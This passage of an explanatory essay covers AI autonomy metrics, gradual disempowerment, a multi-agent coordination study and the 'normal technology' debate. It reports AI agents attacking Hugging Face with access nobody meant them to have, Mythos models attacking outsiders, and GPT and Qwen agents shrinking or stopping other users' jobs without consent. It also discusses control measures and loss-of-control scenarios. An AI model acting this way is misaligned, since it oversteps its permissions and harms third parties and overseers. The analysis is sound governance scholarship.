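It would also need to define full autonomy, and researchers disagree about what that means. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that writes and runs programs for an assigned task could therefore fall outside this definition but be fully autonomous under another. Many of the works that *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews treat a system as less autonomous the more it depends on its designer's knowledge instead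 of its own learning. Adewumi and colleagues don't think a ban on self-chosen objectives would be enough, because they regard even autonomous weapons that only adapt to their surroundings as an existential threat if no one oversees them responsibly.

### The same model in two jobs

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give each system four separate scores from 0 to 5 instead of placing it on a single scale. The scores measure autonomy (how far the system acts without direction), efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity (how complicated a goal it can pursue) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do).

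The efficacy score depends on how large a system's effects are and where it acts. A system that only observes scores 0, and one with small effects in a simulation scores 1. Acting on the world through people adds one point, acting directly on physical objects adds two, and larger effects add up to two more. AlphaGo scores 1 because it could affect only a game, while a Waymo self-driving car scores 4.

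Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention the difference between an AI financial adviser that recommends trades and one that carries them out. Suppose a bank uses the same model for both jobs. Their scales would give roughly these profiles:

| Dimension | Recommends trades | Carries out trades |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2: a person must stay involved | 4: acts alone in normal conditions |
| Efficacy | 2: a person has to act on its advice | 3: can act through computer systems |
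| Goal complexity | 4 | 4 |
| Generality | 3 | 3 |

The model took the same computation to train whether it advises a human trader or trades by itself, and it would score the same on a test of financial knowledge, so a threshold for either measure would treat the two uses alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model recommends or makes 1,000 trades a month, that 1% of them are bad, that each bad trade costs the bank $50,000, and that a human trader rejects four out of five bad recommendations. The bank would lose $100,000 a month if the model advised and $500,000 if it traded by itself.

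The AI Act partly makes up for this with separate rules for high-risk systems, which depend on what a system is for. But the Digital Omnibus has postponed these rules (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

The profiles also have gaps. A program that trades online works neither through people nor on physical objects, so it has no obvious place on the efficacy scale. The same problem applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which did their damage entirely online. The score of 3 is taken from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rating of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. A larger gap is that the profiles omit propensity, since goal complexity measures the goals a system is able to pursue rather than those it does pursue. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 could have identical profiles in the same job, despite the huge difference in how often they attacked outsiders.

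### What a limit on autonomy misses

A strict limit on autonomy would not stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. The models in the biology trial took no laboratory action themselves, and they would still have taken none if they had been good enough to help every participant succeed.

Human approval can also become a formality. A person who has to approve 600 actions in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, and may stop reading them after the first hundred. The system would then be acting alone in practice, even though it complied with a rule that requires approval.

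Autonomy is also harder to limit before a model is released. The developer already knows how much computation it used for training, but customers decide later how much autonomy the model has, when they add a scaffold and connect it to their accounts. If the developer has published the model's parameters, anyone can do this without the developer's knowledge. A limit on autonomy would therefore have to apply to the people who deploy a model as well as the company that trained it.

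Some systems have a great deal of autonomy but little power to hurt anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't consider full autonomy desirable in general, but they make an exception for a limited, well-aligned system whose effects stay completely contained. A program that plays board games against itself could qualify. A limit on autonomy that ignored efficacy would restrict that program while allowing thousands of chatbots to advise people on money, voting and work. Each chatbot could follow its instructions and still contribute to a harm that was not the goal of any of them.

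## Gradual disempowerment: losing control to systems that intend nothing of the kind

People could lose control of their future even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through a long series of reasonable decisions to let machines do work that people used to do. Nobody needs to want this result, unlike in Carlsmith's scenario, where a planning system takes power, or in cases of misuse, where a person supplies the harmful aim. Steady progress would be enough, without a sudden jump in ability, if it continued until machines could do nearly every job better or more cheaply than people.

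### Why economies serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an economy, state or culture aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also serve people because they need people to run, and the paper suggests this dependence matters more. A café needs farmers, drivers and baristas, and their wages let them buy coffee. According to figures the paper cites, workers in the United States had received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending made up about 70%.

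Earlier machines took over some tasks and left others to people. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. If AI can do both, companies will have little reason to pay wages, and people without wages will have little influence over what companies produce.

Gradual disempowerment need not make people poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 and people decide how to spend 70 of it. Later it produces 1,000, and people receive 140 from shares and state payments. They are twice as rich, but the share of the economy they direct has fallen from 70% to 14%, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs. It could happen if AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy. If necessities became three times as expensive while incomes only doubled, people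 could afford a third less of them.

Wages may not be much of a warning sign. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before automation is complete.

### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and run the courts. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need helped push states to educate their citizens and give them political rights.

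AI could make states less dependent on taxpayers. Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, and 80 of them depend on people going to work, so a general strike would threaten most of its income. If AI did most of the work and the government collected 400 units, with only 10 depending on people's jobs, a strike would threaten just 2.5% of its income. The government could afford to treat its citizens much better, but it would have less need to. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because they can buy the loyalty of elites and the army without relying much on ordinary taxpayers.

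Security forces are another check on a government's power, because even a dictator depends on soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Autonomous weapons would obey without hesitation, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it began. Developers might train the weapons to refuse unlawful orders, but the check would then depend on whoever controlled the training.

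Finally, AI systems could draft laws, interpret them and decide cases. If laws became too complicated for anyone to follow without an AI system, citizens would find it harder to use them against the state.

Each change might look like an improvement, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster public services. Elections could continue throughout. Ministers would still sign the laws, but only after asking an AI system what to propose and what existing law allows. A government that then wanted to restrict civil liberties would risk little, because it would not lose much revenue or many soldiers.

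### Why other institutions may not help

States regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, so one institution might correct another. But influence between institutions can also do damage, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise lobby for laws that let them replace more, and spend some of the extra profit on further lobbying.

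Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a remedy in one area may shift the problem to another. If wages collapsed, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could still buy what they needed, but they would depend on the state, which would no longer need them. A government could threaten to stop a protester's payments, for example. A state that regulated AI-generated media to protect its culture would likewise gain power over what its citizens read.

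### How much agency the argument assumes

The AI systems in this scenario need ability and autonomy, but they don't need aims hostile to people. Institutions grant the autonomy. For example, a bank that lets a model approve loans without review has given it power over borrowers, regardless of what the model tends to pursue. Kulveit and colleagues write that people and institutions "following their local incentives" could be enough to cause the loss of human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents.

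Even an AI that only answers questions could contribute to gradual disempowerment if ministers always followed its advice. Building AI as a tool, as Karnofsky proposed, therefore wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment. Removing goals from the model, as Bengio's group proposes, wouldn't prevent it either if institutions still relied on the model to do their work.

AI systems can also create a piece of culture and help preserve it without anyone aiming to spread it. An example that did little harm began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. People posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

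The institutions in this scenario still have goals. A company pursues profit and a state pursues security, and on List's account both can be agents. Until now they have had to work through people, who could object, resign or go on strike. AI would let them pursue the same goals with fewer people able to obstruct them.

The paper's most extreme outcomes, such as an economy devoted almost entirely to computing projects that serve no human purpose, seem harder to explain if no machine wants anything. If people also own every company, it is unclear who would keep paying for those projects. Rivalry might explain some of the spending, since each company or state could need more computers to keep up with the others. The paper also suggests that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, but then what those systems pursue matters a great deal. The case for relative disempowerment is stronger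 because it depends less on what machines want.

### Could people still intervene?

Owners, voters and regulators could take decisions back from AI systems if they disliked the results. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners would, because a company that insisted on human judgement might lose to faster rivals. They also cite an argument that wealth alone doesn't preserve power during rapid change. England's landed aristocracy, for example, was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

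Regulators could require human oversight of important decisions, tax AI revenue or restrict what AI systems may own. The paper recommends all of these, but mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. A country that gave up the economic benefits might also fall behind countries that didn't. Intervention would therefore be expensive, but it could still work, and the best time for it is while governments still need their citizens.

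*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The assumption matters because people keep some leverage as long as any essential work depends on them. If AI did 95% of a country's work, the people who did the other 5% could still bring the country to a halt. But only those workers would have that leverage, not citizens in general.

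Well-aligned AI systems might also warn people in time, but competitors can have reason to go ahead despite a warning. Suppose that two rival companies each earn 10 while people run them. If one hands its decisions to AI, it earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both do, each earns 8. An honest AI adviser would tell them that they will both end up worse off, but each would still hand over its decisions, because doing so pays better whatever the other does. They need an enforceable agreement, which a warning alone doesn't provide. AI advisers could help to negotiate and monitor one, though, so the objection has some force. Kulveit and colleagues call for better bargaining tools, and for AI delegates that could represent people's interests quickly enough to keep up with their competitors.

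### One agent for each person

Giving everyone their own AI agent can cause problems of its own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with groups in which one agent, the coordinator, served everyone. The users wanted different things from a resource that couldn't satisfy them all. The coordinator received every request, while each separate agent began with only its own user's. The study used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and tested up to five Claude, GPT and Qwen models, usually running each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

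The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, followed by Claude Sonnet 5, when the agents in a team could communicate.

| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 16 researchers share a budget for running AI jobs overnight | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Four programmers share machines that test code before a release | Value of the fixes included, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
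| Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic | Patient booked in time, and the person displaced rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
| 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking | The final order honours one user's particular request | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

Without messages, the research teams achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), though they could still read shared patient notes.

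Many of the failures resembled those of a badly run office. As research teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, some patients' details arrived over several calls. When Opus 5 teams failed to book one of these patients properly, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. In the shared orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but the request was often not yet in the text the agent was working from.

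Other behaviour was more aggressive. In the research setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A good result for the group therefore doesn't rule out conduct that some members would strongly object to.

Simple changes often closed the gap. When Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic's agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call, the success rate rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams then beat their coordinators. In the research setting, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. For the shared orders, the researchers reran failed attempts and blocked each agent from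 placing an order until it had read its messages. With this block, 73.1% of the failed Opus 5 attempts succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without it.

These results support one step in the argument for gradual disempowerment, that agents can each serve someone and still produce a poor result for the group. They don't show people losing influence over institutions, and they include no comparison with human teams, which might have done just as badly. But the remedies relied on someone with authority to set rules for the whole group, and Paliskara and colleagues note that shared workspaces may have no such person. Competing companies and countries often don't either. A single coordinator for a whole economy would solve that problem by concentrating power, which is the kind of shifted burden Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

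### Limiting power instead of intelligence

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that people will keep control. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. In their view, power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, rather than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools give them far more power.

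Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Writers who worry about superintelligence fear that more capable systems will gain more power and then escape control. These writers tend to think this gain in power is unavoidable, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power that systems can acquire.

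They recommend monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a system access only to what its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because people would either stop checking or lose to less careful competitors. They expect more and more human work to consist of specifying and controlling what AI does.

The essay gives two main reasons to expect this. First, organisations change slowly, so they have time to learn. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Second, organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would not get a more important job.

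Like Kulveit and colleagues, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality, concentrated power and democratic decline, but they consider these risks unlikely to be existential. The two groups disagree largely about whether institutions will stop handing over control before they have handed over too much. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that market forces will mostly encourage institutions to keep control, since unreliable AI is bad for business.

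A simple calculation suggests that companies have less incentive to keep human reviewers as AI improves. Suppose a company's AI makes 1,000 decisions a month, each mistake costs $5,000, and a reviewer who costs $10,000 a month catches 80% of them. If 1% of the decisions are wrong, the reviewer prevents $40,000 in losses and is worth keeping. If 0.1% are wrong, the reviewer prevents only $4,000 in losses, so the company saves money by removing the reviewer. That may be the right financial decision for the company, but the calculation leaves out any influence that people lose when thousands of companies do the same.

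The essay's own examples support this. Cruise, a self-driving car company with a weaker safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Social media companies faced much less pressure, partly because it is hard to prove which harms their algorithms cause. Gradual disempowerment would be more like the harms of social media than like a car crash, because no single decision would clearly have caused the damage.

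### Objections and the events of 2026

Critics question whether "normal" is the right word. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes that a technology must resemble earlier ones just because its effects arrive gradually, and thinks that controlling AI may require technical breakthroughs. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* raises the question of what people will do once machines do the thinking. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to mental work, but this time there may be no other kind of work to move to. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify and supervise the work. That is plausible only as long as people supervise better than another AI system would, or the law requires a person to do it.

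In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asks whether AI is normal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees that its economic effects have been ordinary so far, citing low unemployment and rising wages even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. Those figures also fit the early part of Kulveit and colleagues' model, so they can't settle the longer-term dispute. Thompson's main objection to calling AI normal is that it develops dangerous abilities its makers didn't foresee, which could justify extraordinary government restrictions.

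Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 that their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. They favour resilience, meaning defences spread across society, over keeping dangerous AI out of people's hands. Controls on nuclear weapons could target enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match leading systems within months.

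The attacks by AI agents that summer were a harder test of the 2025 essay, which predicted that systems would show they were reliable before anyone gave them real power. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, and they used access that nobody had meant them to have. However, OpenAI did not monitor those tests, which supports the essay's claim that the controls around a model matter as much as its goals.

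In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) offered what they called a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They observed that the safety community largely saw the incidents as a crisis for alignment. Two months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described alignment as one part of a broad set of defences and resilience as the most neglected part. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but say adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

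Their new research organisation, STABL, plans to study how quickly AI spreads and how it affects labour markets. Kulveit and colleagues want to track similar measures, including AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If that proportion stayed low while the systems became much more capable, it would support the view that institutions can limit the power they hand over. If it rose quickly even where people wanted to keep control, it would strengthen the gradual disempowerment argument.
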